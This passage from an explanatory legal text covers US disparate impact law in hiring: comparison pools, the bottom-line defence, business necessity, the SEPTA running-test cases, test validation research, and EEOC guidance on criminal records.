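Both measures need a comparison pool, and choosing a different one can turn a large disparity into a small one. For example, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a 1977 Supreme Court case, the federal government accused a suburban St. Louis school district of discriminating against Black teachers. In the first two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers in March 1972, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

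The trial judge compared the Black share of the district's teachers with the Black share of its pupils, which was about 2%, and saw nothing wrong. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should instead be with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. The parties disagreed about whether that market included the city of St. Louis. The government counted the city and the surrounding county, where 15.4% of teachers were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black and might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%.

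| | City and county (15.4% Black) | County alone (5.7% Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Black teachers expected among 405 hires | 62 | 23 |
| Black teachers hired | 15 | 15 |
| Shortfall in standard deviations | More than six | Less than two |

The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which of the two figures, or one in between, was fairer. A small change in the figure would be enough to change the result. By the same formula, the shortfall reaches two standard deviations if about 6.1% of the available teachers were Black, and three if about 7.7% were.

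Justice John Paul Stevens would have ruled for the government at once. His dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, noted that a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired lived in the city, so the city clearly belonged in the market. He said even the lower figure tended to show discrimination, if only weakly. One of his law clerks had calculated that random hiring would produce a shortfall that large only about 5% of the time. The clerk apparently counted only shortfalls. Counting equally large surpluses as well would roughly double the probability, which is consistent with a result below two standard deviations. Justice William Brennan, who joined the majority, agreed that the lower figure could not help the district. A result below the threshold leaves chance as a possible explanation, but it is not evidence that the hiring was fair.

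The Court also considered which employees to count. In 1972–73, the number of Black teachers on Hazelwood's whole staff was more than six standard deviations below the number expected from the same 5.7% figure. But many of the staff had been hired before the law applied, while new hires showed what the district had done since.

Data on actual applicants would have been even better, and the Court said they would be "very relevant" if available. Applicant data show how an employer chose among the people who applied. But they can understate a disparity if the employer influenced who applied. Hazelwood had recruited at mostly white colleges and made no serious effort to recruit at Missouri's two mostly Black four-year colleges. A job's requirements can also deter people from applying, as in *Dothard*, decided the same day.

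General population figures work best when most people could do the job or learn it quickly. The Court accepted them for truck drivers, but for teachers it wanted a pool limited to people with the necessary qualifications. In *Wards Cove*, it rejected a comparison between two sets of jobs for a similar reason.

Limiting the pool to qualified people can also hide the disparity. If the delivery company compares only applicants who have diplomas, its diploma rule will appear to exclude nobody. A challenged requirement therefore cannot define who is qualified, at least until the employer has justified it.

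Combining pools is risky too. Suppose one of the delivery company's depots hires 50% of applicants from either group and another hires 10%. If 80 of 100 group A applicants apply to the first depot and 80 of 100 group B applicants apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other depot, the company hires 42 people from group A and 18 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.43 and z is 3.7, although neither depot favours either group. The workers would need a different theory, perhaps that the company steers group B applicants towards the depot with the lower hiring rate.

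### Whether a balanced final result is a defence

Hiring usually takes several steps, and a later step can cancel out a disparity from an earlier one, as happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent, they first had to pass a written test, and all four failed. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to narrow the racial gap in results, but a wide gap remained.

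| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The gap in pass rates was about 3.8 standard deviations, so the test had an adverse impact by either measure. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative action programme. It had then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates who took the test than of the white candidates who did. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

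The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan relied on section 703(a)(2) of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify workers in ways that would tend to deprive "any individual of employment opportunities." The test had deprived Teal of the opportunity to compete for promotion, and promoting 11 other Black candidates did not restore it. He compared the case to an earlier one in which an employer refused to hire mothers of preschool children for a job. Women held at least 75% of those positions, but this did not excuse the rule. Under the decision in Teal's case, the test was still legal if Connecticut could show that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

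Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the dissenters, thought the majority had confused claims about how an employer treated an individual with claims about how its practices affected a group. Teal had no evidence that the state had treated her worse because of her race. Her case depended entirely on figures for Black candidates as a group, so Powell thought it unfair to stop the state from answering with figures showing that the group had done better overall.

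Justices Brennan and Powell disagreed, in effect, about the purpose of disparate impact law. Powell argued that group figures are a way to infer that a particular worker suffered discrimination. On that view, a good overall result weakens the inference. Brennan argued that the purpose is to remove obstacles unrelated to the job, which would make later promotions irrelevant to someone whom the obstacle has already stopped. Brennan's position fits the words of section 703(a)(2) better, but his rule gives employers less reason to correct a disparity after the fact.

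The federal government was also divided. The Justice Department supported Connecticut, but the EEOC declined to join its brief. Under section 4C of the Guidelines, the agencies do not usually act against a single step if the whole process has no adverse impact. They make exceptions, for instance when courts have already found that a requirement such as minimum height is not related to similar jobs. The Court treated this as a policy about which cases the agencies bring, not as a reading of Title VII. An employer with a balanced final result might therefore face no government action and still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant who failed the first test.

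### Tracing the gap to a particular practice

Under *Teal*, workers can challenge one step of a selection process even when the overall results are balanced. Challenging an imbalance in the overall results is harder, because the imbalance does not by itself identify an unlawful step. Section 703(k)(1)(B) of Title VII requires workers to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact.

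At the delivery company, 200 white people and 200 Black people might apply. The diploma rule lets through 180 white applicants and 120 Black applicants, and an interview then passes half of each group. The company hires 90 white applicants and 60 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. Workers who challenge the interview will fail at the first step, because the interview passed both groups at the same rate. Workers who challenge the diploma rule can move on to whether the job justifies it. An employer does not have to justify a specific practice if it proves that the practice does not cause the disparity.

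The steps of a selection process are easy to separate when each one has a pass mark and the employer keeps records, but much harder to separate when managers choose the person they prefer. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Clara Watson, a Black bank employee who applied for four promotions to supervisory jobs and lost each one to a white applicant. The bank had no precise criteria for these jobs and relied on the judgment of white supervisors who knew the candidates and the work.

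Before *Watson*, the Court had applied disparate impact only to standardised requirements such as tests, diplomas and minimum height. It extended the doctrine to subjective judgment in that case because an employer could otherwise have avoided *Griggs* by adding an interview to its diploma rule and calling the result a matter of judgment. The justices also recognised that supervisors who mean no harm may still act on unconscious stereotypes.

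The main objection was that employers cannot validate a supervisor's impression of a candidate as they can a test. Employers who could not defend themselves against lawsuits might quietly hire by quota, although Title VII does not require preferences to correct an imbalance. Writing for four justices on this point, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged the danger and relied on demanding standards of proof to limit it. Workers would have to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity and provide statistics strong enough to suggest causation. She did not set a number of standard deviations that would always be enough, and she described the four-fifths rule as only a rule of thumb.

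In *Wards Cove* (1989), a Supreme Court majority adopted the requirement that workers identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. Under an exception that Congress added in 1991, a court may treat a whole hiring process as one practice if workers prove that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A natural example is a process in which a manager reads the application, talks to the candidate and decides without scoring anything. The congressional memorandum on the 1991 Act gives another example, the height and weight limits in *Dothard*, which were two parts of one attempt to measure strength. Whether the exception covers software that combines many inputs into a single score is now an important question for automated hiring tools.

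Even with the exception, workers must still identify a common practice when many managers make separate decisions. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women tried to sue as a class over pay and promotions, which the company largely left to local managers. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that an overall gap between men and women and a policy of giving managers discretion did not identify a specific practice that tied the claims together. *Watson* still allows a claim about one supervisor's discretion or a single office, but the number of workers involved is often too small to produce a statistically significant result.

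Even after workers identify the right practice, an employer may object that it did not cause the underlying difference. The delivery company, for example, did not run the schools that left fewer Black applicants with diplomas. On the usual reading of Title VII, this objection fails because the company's own rule turns the difference in schooling into a difference in hiring. *Griggs* depended on that step. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion would require "robust causality", making such claims harder to prove.

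## Job-relatedness and business necessity

Once workers have proved that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must persuade the court that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Title VII defines neither term. "Job related" suggests that some connection to the work is enough, while "necessity" suggests that the employer could not manage without the practice. Courts must interpret the phrase using decisions from before *Wards Cove*, but those decisions describe what the employer must prove in about half a dozen ways.

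### Griggs and Albemarle

*Griggs* supports both a strict and a lenient reading of business necessity. Chief Justice Burger called business necessity "the touchstone," and in the next sentence prohibited practices that an employer cannot show to be related to job performance. His best-known phrase, "a manifest relationship to the employment in question," could mean little more than obvious relevance. But Duke Power lost even though it believed its requirements would improve its workforce overall, so an employer needs more than a belief that educated people make better workers.

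The employer in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) had gone further and commissioned a study. A paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, required a high school diploma and two ability tests for its more skilled jobs. According to *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis*, the tests were the Beta and the Wonderlic, the latter of which Duke Power had also used. While preparing for trial, the mill hired an industrial psychologist, who compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings in ten groups of jobs. In several groups, the correlation between higher scores and better ratings was statistically significant.

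The Supreme Court still found the study inadequate. Nobody had analysed what skills the jobs required, so a good result for one group of jobs was weak evidence for another. The ratings were subjective, and the Court could not tell what the supervisors had been judging. The psychologist had also studied experienced workers near the top of the mill's career ladders, while the applicants were, in the Court's words, "younger, largely inexperienced, and in many instances nonwhite." Under *Albemarle*, an employer has to show by professionally accepted methods that a test predicts performance in important parts of the particular job.

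The employer that favours former high school wrestlers would have similar trouble, since its only evidence is managers' reviews.

Later decisions supported both strict and lenient readings of the standard. A footnote in *Dothard* (1977) required a discriminatory practice to be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance." Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, the Court considered a rule against employing people who take methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. It remarked that the rule significantly served safety and efficiency, even if those goals did not require it. Both cases came before *Wards Cove*, so each side can say that Congress endorsed its reading.

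The drafting history does not settle how strict the business necessity standard is either. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush vetoed a bill under which a practice would have had to be "required by business necessity." Congress replaced "required by" with "consistent with" in the 1991 Act, and supporters of the strict and lenient readings both claimed victory.

### How high an employer can set the bar

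Many disputes are about the pass mark rather than the test. In the Third Circuit's *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (SEPTA) (1999), five women challenged a running test for transit police in Philadelphia. SEPTA rejected anyone who could not run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of male applicants and 6.7% of female applicants passed, an impact ratio of 0.12. SEPTA conceded the disparity, so the remaining dispute was over whether it could justify the run.

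Paul Davis, an exercise physiologist, designed the run. He asked 20 experienced officers how fast an officer should be able to run a mile in full gear, and they estimated 11.78 minutes. Davis rejected their estimate because he thought anyone could meet it. He decided that officers needed an aerobic capacity of 50 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. When he saw that this would have a "draconian" effect on women, he lowered the figure to 42.5, which corresponds to running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. The trial judge's findings did not explain how Davis knew that the lower figure was sufficient.

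SEPTA's statisticians found that fitter officers made more arrests and received more commendations, and the trial judge ruled for SEPTA. The appeals court reversed, holding that a pass mark with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question." Evidence that fitter officers do better shows that fitness is relevant, but it would support any pass mark, as one of SEPTA's own experts had testified. If such evidence were enough, an employer could exclude nearly all women from any physical job by setting the mark high enough.

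The judges also doubted the evidence. Officers with a capacity below 37 had made an average of 13.6 arrests, compared with 13.9 for officers at 48 or above. Many serving officers had failed the fitness test, and SEPTA had promoted or commended some of them. It had also hired a woman who failed the run, because of a clerical error. She was later nominated repeatedly for Officer of the Year, and SEPTA made her one of its two defensive tactics instructors.

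The case went back to the trial judge, who heard more evidence and ruled for SEPTA again. This time the Third Circuit agreed, in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002). The decisive study measured performance on 12 job standards. People who passed the run succeeded at rates of 70% to 90%, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed it.

The women replied that some people who failed the run could still do the job, so the pass mark was not a minimum. The majority thought this argument would make almost any test illegal, since even someone with a 1% chance of doing the job successfully would count as qualified. It took "minimum qualifications" to mean that a person is "likely to be able to do the job." It also noted that nearly all the women who trained for the run passed it, and thought it reasonable to expect applicants to train.

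Judge Theodore McKee dissented. SEPTA did not require recruits to meet the standard when they started patrolling, and officers who later fell below it kept their jobs with no demonstrated harm to the public. The majority answered that only an arbitrator's ruling for their union had kept SEPTA from disciplining those officers. That ruling explains why SEPTA tolerated unfit officers, but not why they seemed to do the job well.

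### Jobs in which mistakes are dangerous

Other courts have asked less of employers when public safety is at risk. In the leading case, *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the federal appeals court in Denver upheld a requirement that flight officers have a college degree and 500 hours of flying experience. It reasoned that when a job demands great skill and a bad hire could endanger lives, the employer bears a "correspondingly lighter burden." In *Davis v. City of Dallas* (1985), the federal appeals court in New Orleans extended this reasoning to police officers and upheld requirements about college education, recent marijuana use and traffic violations.

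Judge Joseph Weis, who dissented from the 1999 decision, would have applied the *Spurlock* rule to SEPTA. Its officers patrol alone and on foot, and sometimes run five to eight blocks to help a colleague. He argued that an employer should not have to wait for an accident before adopting a precaution. The Third Circuit majority replied that Congress had endorsed only Supreme Court decisions, and the Supreme Court had never adopted *Spurlock*. The majority also saw no need for a separate rule, because an officer who endangers the public is not doing the job successfully.

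The Supreme Court has not chosen between these readings. SEPTA asked it to review the 1999 decision, and the Justice Department, which had sued SEPTA alongside the women, opposed review in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The department has since changed its position on the doctrine as a whole, and its 2026 opinion would make the employer's showing easier, as Daily Report noted.

### One run under each reading

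Suppose a city adopts SEPTA's run for its own police recruits and gathers better evidence than SEPTA had. For one intake, it trains all 600 recruits regardless of their results on the run, then checks which of them can do the physical parts of patrol work.

| Time for 1.5 miles | Recruits | Able to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 minutes | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| 12 to 13 minutes | 100 | 80 (80%) |
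| 13 to 14 minutes | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Over 14 minutes | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The run clearly predicts some aspect of job performance, but whether the city can require applicants to finish it in 12 minutes depends on how the court reads the statute.

| Reading | What the city must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Manifest relationship," read loosely | Faster runners do the work better | The city wins |
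| *Albemarle* | A sound study connects the run to this job | The city wins, because it studied its own recruits and their actual tasks |
| *Lanning*, 1999 | The pass mark is the minimum that the job requires | The city probably loses, because most recruits who take 12 to 13 minutes can do the work |
| *Lanning*, 2002 | Recruits who fail are unlikely to be able to do the work | Uncertain |
| *Spurlock* | The run reduces a serious risk | The city wins |

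The result is uncertain because it depends on which groups are compared. The city would point out that 90% of the faster runners can do the work, compared with only 150 (38%) of the 400 recruits who take longer than 12 minutes. The women would point to the 100 recruits who just miss the mark, 80% of whom can do the work. SEPTA's figures compared everyone who passed with everyone who failed. That comparison can strongly support having a pass mark, but it cannot show where the mark should be.

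Under *Spurlock*, the city could also argue that one in five of the recruits who just miss the mark could not do the work, twice the rate among those who pass. If the city had no study of its own and relied on SEPTA's, it would have trouble under *Albemarle* unless it showed that the two jobs were similar. The Third Circuit raised the same objection in 1999, because the trial judge had cited a study that Davis did for a Maryland county police force without finding that the two jobs were comparable.

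### Three ways to validate a test

Employers usually meet their burden by validating the hiring criterion. Under the Uniform Guidelines, they can do this with three kinds of evidence, each of which normally starts with an analysis of the job.

| Kind of validation | What the employer shows |
|---|---|
| Criterion-related | People with higher scores do better on a measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion |
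| Content | The test is a representative sample of the work |
| Construct | The test measures an underlying trait, or construct, and people need that trait to do the job well |

Content validation suits a typing test for typists. The employer studies what its typists produce, has applicants type similar documents, and can defend the test without statistics on later performance. It still has to defend the pass mark, since a requirement of 90 words a minute is hard to justify if the current typists manage well at 60. Ranking applicants by score is easier to justify for typists than for most jobs. The Third Circuit gave a typing exam as an example of the rare test for which "more is better" might be a sufficient argument, because the exam covers nearly everything a typist does.

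A cognitive test, which measures general reasoning ability, does not sample the work in this way, and the Guidelines do not accept content validation for a test of intelligence. The employer therefore needs a criterion-related study. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires people without looking at the scores, and compares the scores with performance a year or so later. In a concurrent study, the employer tests its current employees and compares their scores with their performance now. A concurrent study is quicker, but current employees may be unlike applicants, as they were at the Albemarle mill, and may not try as hard.

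A personality score also needs a criterion-related study in most cases. Construct validation is possible in principle, but the employer would have to show both that its questionnaire measures a trait such as conscientiousness and that people with more of that trait do the job better. Tippins, in *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, told the EEOC that agreement between two measures of customer service does not show that either predicts job performance. The trial judge in *Lanning* treated Davis's run as a construct-validated test, with aerobic capacity as the trait.

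Tippins, an industrial psychologist, spoke for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who design and study tests for employers. She explained that the profession now treats validity as a single question, whether the evidence supports what the employer infers from a score, rather than dividing it into three types. The three kinds of study are different sources of that evidence. On this view, a correlation alone is not enough. The employer also needs a job analysis that helps explain why the score predicts performance, and hiring models that rest only on correlation may lack one.

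### What a validity coefficient means

A criterion-related study usually produces a validity coefficient, r, which is the correlation between test scores and performance. It is 0 if the scores predict nothing and 1 if they predict performance perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores account for, so a test with r = 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance.

A test that explains only nine percent of the variation in job performance can still help an employer choose better than it would without the test. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60% of the applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half on the job, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. An employer with many applicants gains more because it can hire only the top scorers. If it hires the top tenth, its average hire will perform about half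 a standard deviation better than the average applicant would.

By the same figures, about 40% of the people in the bottom half on the test would have been above-average workers. As with the driving certificate, the test wrongly rejects a larger share of the capable people in a group with lower average scores.

The Guidelines set no minimum for the correlation coefficient, r. They generally accept a relationship that is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a very weak one will qualify if the study includes enough employees. In a study of 1,000 people, r = 0.07 is significant, although it accounts for half of one percent of the variance. The Guidelines therefore call for closer review when a large study finds a low coefficient and the test has a large adverse impact.

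### How well common methods predict performance

For more than twenty years, the standard source on how well hiring methods predict job performance was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put cognitive tests near the top with a validity of 0.51. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that many of the older estimates were too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) listed the old and new estimates alongside the average difference between Black and white test takers' scores on each method.

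| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | White average minus Black average, in standard deviations | Black pass rate if half of white applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 21% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 46% |
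| Conscientiousness score | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 53% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 37% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers by a common standard. This method now has the highest estimated validity in the table, and at this pass mark it just meets the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the cognitive test. A stricter pass mark lowers both ratios, to about 0.65 for the interview and 0.19 for the cognitive test if only 10% of white applicants pass.

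The estimates fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a statistical correction. Suppose an employer hires only people who score above 80 on a test. A study of its employees will include no one who scored 40, so the test will appear to predict job performance less well than it does among applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they raise the observed correlation to compensate. Earlier researchers had calculated the correction from predictive studies, in which the restriction can be severe, and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning they tested existing employees, and the employers had rarely used the same test to hire them. Sackett and colleagues argued that the correlations from these studies needed little correction.

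Critics answered that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but only if the employer had originally hired with something very similar to the test (a correlation above 0.7) and had accepted no more than about a tenth of applicants. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions. *A reply to commentaries on Revisiting the design of selection systems* accepts that correcting for range restriction is right in principle when researchers have the information to do it. The dispute is about what to do when they don't, which is usually the case. Sackett and colleagues prefer to make no correction, which risks underestimating a test's validity.

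Another objection is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reanalysed some of Hunter's data and found that cognitive tests had a validity of 0.49 against hands-on tests of job tasks, compared with 0.27 against supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues respond that a hands-on test shows what people can do when someone is watching, while most employers care about what they do on an ordinary day. Both points could be right, and an employer defending a test may need to say which kind of performance it wants.

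*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowered the estimated validity of cognitive tests again, to 0.22, using studies from this century. One possible reason for the drop is that manufacturing dominated the older studies, while performance in many jobs now depends more on working with other people. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argued for continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions.

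Under the new validity estimates, employers lose less by leaving out a cognitive test. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six methods combined, including a cognitive test, an interview and a personality measure. Giving the cognitive test no weight reduced the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Cognitive tests may still be worth using for jobs with long and expensive training because they predict learning well, although nobody had yet recalculated the estimates for learning in the same way.

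The average validity of structured interviews is 0.42, but it also varies widely, with 80% of true values falling between 0.18 and 0.66. An employer that cites the average as evidence for its own interview, without studying that interview, could greatly overstate or understate its validity.

### A modest test in court

In 2005 and 2008, Boston and several other Massachusetts employers used a written test of job knowledge and a rating of education and experience to promote police officers to sergeant. They ranked candidates by the combined score.

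| Year | Black and Hispanic candidates promoted | Other candidates promoted | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 of 224 (4.0%) | 57 of 401 (14.2%) | 0.28 |
| 2008 | 1 of 213 (0.5%) | 25 of 291 (8.6%) | 0.05 |

In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the First Circuit upheld Boston's process for promoting police officers to sergeant, even though the city's own expert thought the written test would not have been valid on its own and that the education and experience rating made the whole process only just valid. The trial judge accepted his opinion, and two of the three appeals judges saw no error. The test covered the law and the department's procedures, which a sergeant needs to know, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether someone can lead a squad.

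The dissenting judge in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* thought Boston had not proved its sergeant exams valid at all. The city relied on a 1991 validation report and a 2000 job analysis, although the trial judge had acknowledged a rule of thumb that a job analysis should be no more than five to eight years old. The dissenting judge also objected that the exams did not test a representative set of the skills a sergeant needs, as content validation requires them to do.

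A different trial judge reached the opposite result on a similar exam. Judge William Young ruled in November 2015 that Boston's 2008 exam for police lieutenants was not sufficiently job related, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. City of Boston*. He revisited the ruling after *Lopez* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum & Order*, where he acknowledged that *Lopez* controlled his analysis but still rejected the exam. Both results can stand because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. The outcome for an employer with a weak validation study may therefore depend on which judge hears its experts.

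### The quarrel over the 1978 standards

Many testing psychologists dislike parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which still divide validity into three types. The psychologists Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks argued in 2011 that the Guidelines were "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice." Critics have long complained that the Guidelines put too much weight on evidence from the employer's own workplace. Schmidt and Hunter argued from 1977 onward that much of the variation between studies of the same test is statistical noise, so an employer can often rely on research done elsewhere.

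Local studies are also expensive, and small employers often cannot do them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs about 85 people with both test scores and performance ratings. For a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 194. A delivery company with 40 drivers could therefore run a sound study of a useful test and find no statistically significant correlation. The Guidelines let employers rely on a study done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough, but proving that requires a job analysis, which also costs money.

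Tonowski (2015), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, replied to McDaniel and colleagues that most of their complaints were really about psychology. He argued that revising the Guidelines would not necessarily resolve them and would create new complications. The continuing argument over range restriction supports this, since an agency that had written the 1998 estimates into a regulation would now be defending figures that many psychologists reject. The spread in Sackett and colleagues' results is also a reason to keep some local evidence, and they say that an average from many studies does not remove the value of a local one.

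The profession has since updated its own standards, most recently in SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association approved. Tippins told the EEOC that much of the document agrees with the Guidelines but that it is stricter in places. For example, under the *Principles* a job analysis should identify which skills a test should measure, while the Guidelines mainly require one to justify the measure of performance. Employers should also validate a test whether or not it has an adverse impact. In 1999, however, the Third Circuit said that an earlier version was "not instructive" where it conflicted with *Griggs*.

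SIOP defended the Guidelines when the federal government began to consider rescinding them. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (SIOP, 2025) "strongly opposes" rescission and asks for a modernised replacement if it happens. SIOP argues that without a common standard, managers will fall back on their own ideas of merit, and employers will have to piece together the rules from court decisions and state laws. SIOP's members have a professional interest in validation. To support its claim that well-designed selection raises productivity by 20% to 50%, SIOP cites the 2022 paper by Sackett and colleagues, whose main finding was that tests predict performance less well than psychologists had thought. The legal argument does not depend on that figure, because employers without the Guidelines would still have to prove job-relatedness to a judge and would know less in advance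 about what evidence the judge would accept.

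## Criminal records and credit history as test cases

Many employers reject applicants with criminal records, and some reject those with bad credit. Both criteria are neutral on their face but correlate with race. The EEOC has issued policy statements on criminal records since 1987, and in the 2010s it sued several employers over criminal and credit checks. It settled some of those cases and lost the two best known because its statistics were poor.

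### Green and the three factors

Buck Green, a 29-year-old Black man, applied in September 1970 to be a clerk at the Missouri Pacific Railroad's headquarters in St. Louis. He disclosed that he had served 21 months in prison for refusing military induction. A personnel officer told him his conviction disqualified him. Since 1948 the railroad had rejected everyone convicted of any crime other than a minor traffic offense.

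Between September 1971 and November 1973, by its own figures, the railroad in *Buck Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad Company* (1975) rejected 174 of 3,282 Black applicants (5.3%) and 118 of 5,206 white applicants (2.3%) because of convictions. The trial judge divided the 174 by all 8,488 applicants, got 2.05%, and called the effect minimal. Judge Myron Bright of the federal appeals court in St. Louis replied that a court must measure a rule's effect on each race separately.

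The four-fifths rule would not have flagged this policy, just as it would not have flagged the hair tests in *Jones v. City of Boston*. The policy's impact ratio was 0.97, but the gap was about 7.5 standard deviations, and Black applicants were more than twice as likely to be rejected.

The railroad offered seven justifications, including cargo theft, liability for hiring violent people, and the "alleged lack of moral character" of people with convictions. It had no study to support the rule, and its own consulting psychologist testified that considering former offenders individually would be better. Bright accepted that the railroad's concerns could matter in particular hiring decisions, but held that they could not justify permanently barring everyone with a conviction from every job.

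The three factors came from the trial judge, who drafted an order after the case returned to him. The order prohibited the railroad from automatically rejecting applicants with convictions, but let it consider a conviction if it took account of the nature and gravity of the offence, the time since the conviction or the end of the sentence, and the nature of the job. The appeals court approved the order in *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad Company* (1977). Nobody had tested whether the factors predict how people behave at work, and the order set no age after which an employer should ignore a conviction.

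### El and the forty-year-old conviction

The Third Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Lanning*, considered how much the age of a conviction matters in *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007). Douglas El got a job driving disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor. The contractor fired him within weeks, when a check showed a conviction for second-degree murder. El had committed the crime 40 years earlier, at 15, in a gang fight. SEPTA's contract permanently excluded anyone convicted of a violent crime.

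The judges doubted that *Griggs* and the testing cases fit SEPTA's criminal record policy, since a criminal record does not measure how well someone drives. They asked whether the policy accurately distinguished applicants who posed an unacceptable risk from those who did not. They also gave little weight to the EEOC's policy statements, because the agency had not explained how it derived them from Title VII.

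SEPTA won because El offered no expert evidence to answer its experts. One of them, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, said people with violent convictions remain somewhat more likely than others to commit violence, though the difference may become small after many years. Another described disabled passengers' vulnerability to abuse. The court said there would have been a question for a jury if El had produced an expert to testify that former offenders eventually pose no more risk than anyone else.

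Two years later, Blumstein himself published evidence of that kind in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), written with Kiminori Nakamura. The study followed people first arrested in New York State in 1980. After about 7.7 years without another arrest, those arrested for robbery at 18 were no more likely to be arrested than other people their age. For burglary, it took 3.8 years. The study did not cover murder, and an employer of drivers for disabled people might reasonably want a margin of safety, but the findings would make a lifetime ban harder to defend.

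### The 2012 guidance

In April 2012, the EEOC issued its *Enforcement Guidance on the Consideration of Arrest and Conviction Records*, which replaced two statements issued in 1987 under Clarence Thomas and one issued in 1990. The guidance cited projections that about 1 in 17 white men would go to prison during their lives, compared with 1 in 6 Hispanic men and 1 in 3 Black men. It also noted that police arrested Black and Hispanic people at two to three times their share of the population.

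If an employer rejected every man who had been to prison, and its applicants matched those projections, the impact ratio would be 0.71 for Black men and 0.89 for Hispanic men. But the projections cover a whole lifetime, and many applicants are young. They also count prison terms, while employers usually ask about convictions, and they describe the national population, not a particular employer's applicants. The EEOC treated national data as a reason to investigate a charge, and an employer could respond with figures for its own applicants.

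The guidance treated arrests and convictions differently because a conviction is usually enough evidence that the conduct occurred, while an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. Arrest records are also often incomplete. A 2006 Justice Department study found that only half of the arrest records in the FBI's database showed how the case ended. The EEOC therefore considered it unlawful to exclude people merely for having been arrested, if the exclusion had a disparate impact. An employer could still act on the conduct behind the arrest. In one of the agency's examples, police arrest an assistant principal after several girls accuse him of touching them. The school may not dismiss him because of the arrest, but it may interview the people involved and dismiss him if it does not believe his explanation.

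According to the EEOC, an employer would consistently meet the business necessity defence in either of two ways. It could validate its exclusion under the Uniform Guidelines, although the agency acknowledged that suitable studies were rare. Or it could use a targeted screen based on the three *Green* factors and then individually assess each applicant the screen flagged. In that assessment, the employer would tell the applicant why they were flagged, let them respond, and consider the response.

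Suppose the delivery company rejects any driver with a conviction. It could replace that rule with one covering drunk driving in the past five years and theft in the past three, if it could justify those periods. An applicant rejected under the new rule might then show that the record belongs to someone else, or that he has driven for another firm without incident since the conviction. The guidance described a screen without this second stage as more likely to be illegal, but it did not say that Title VII always requires one.

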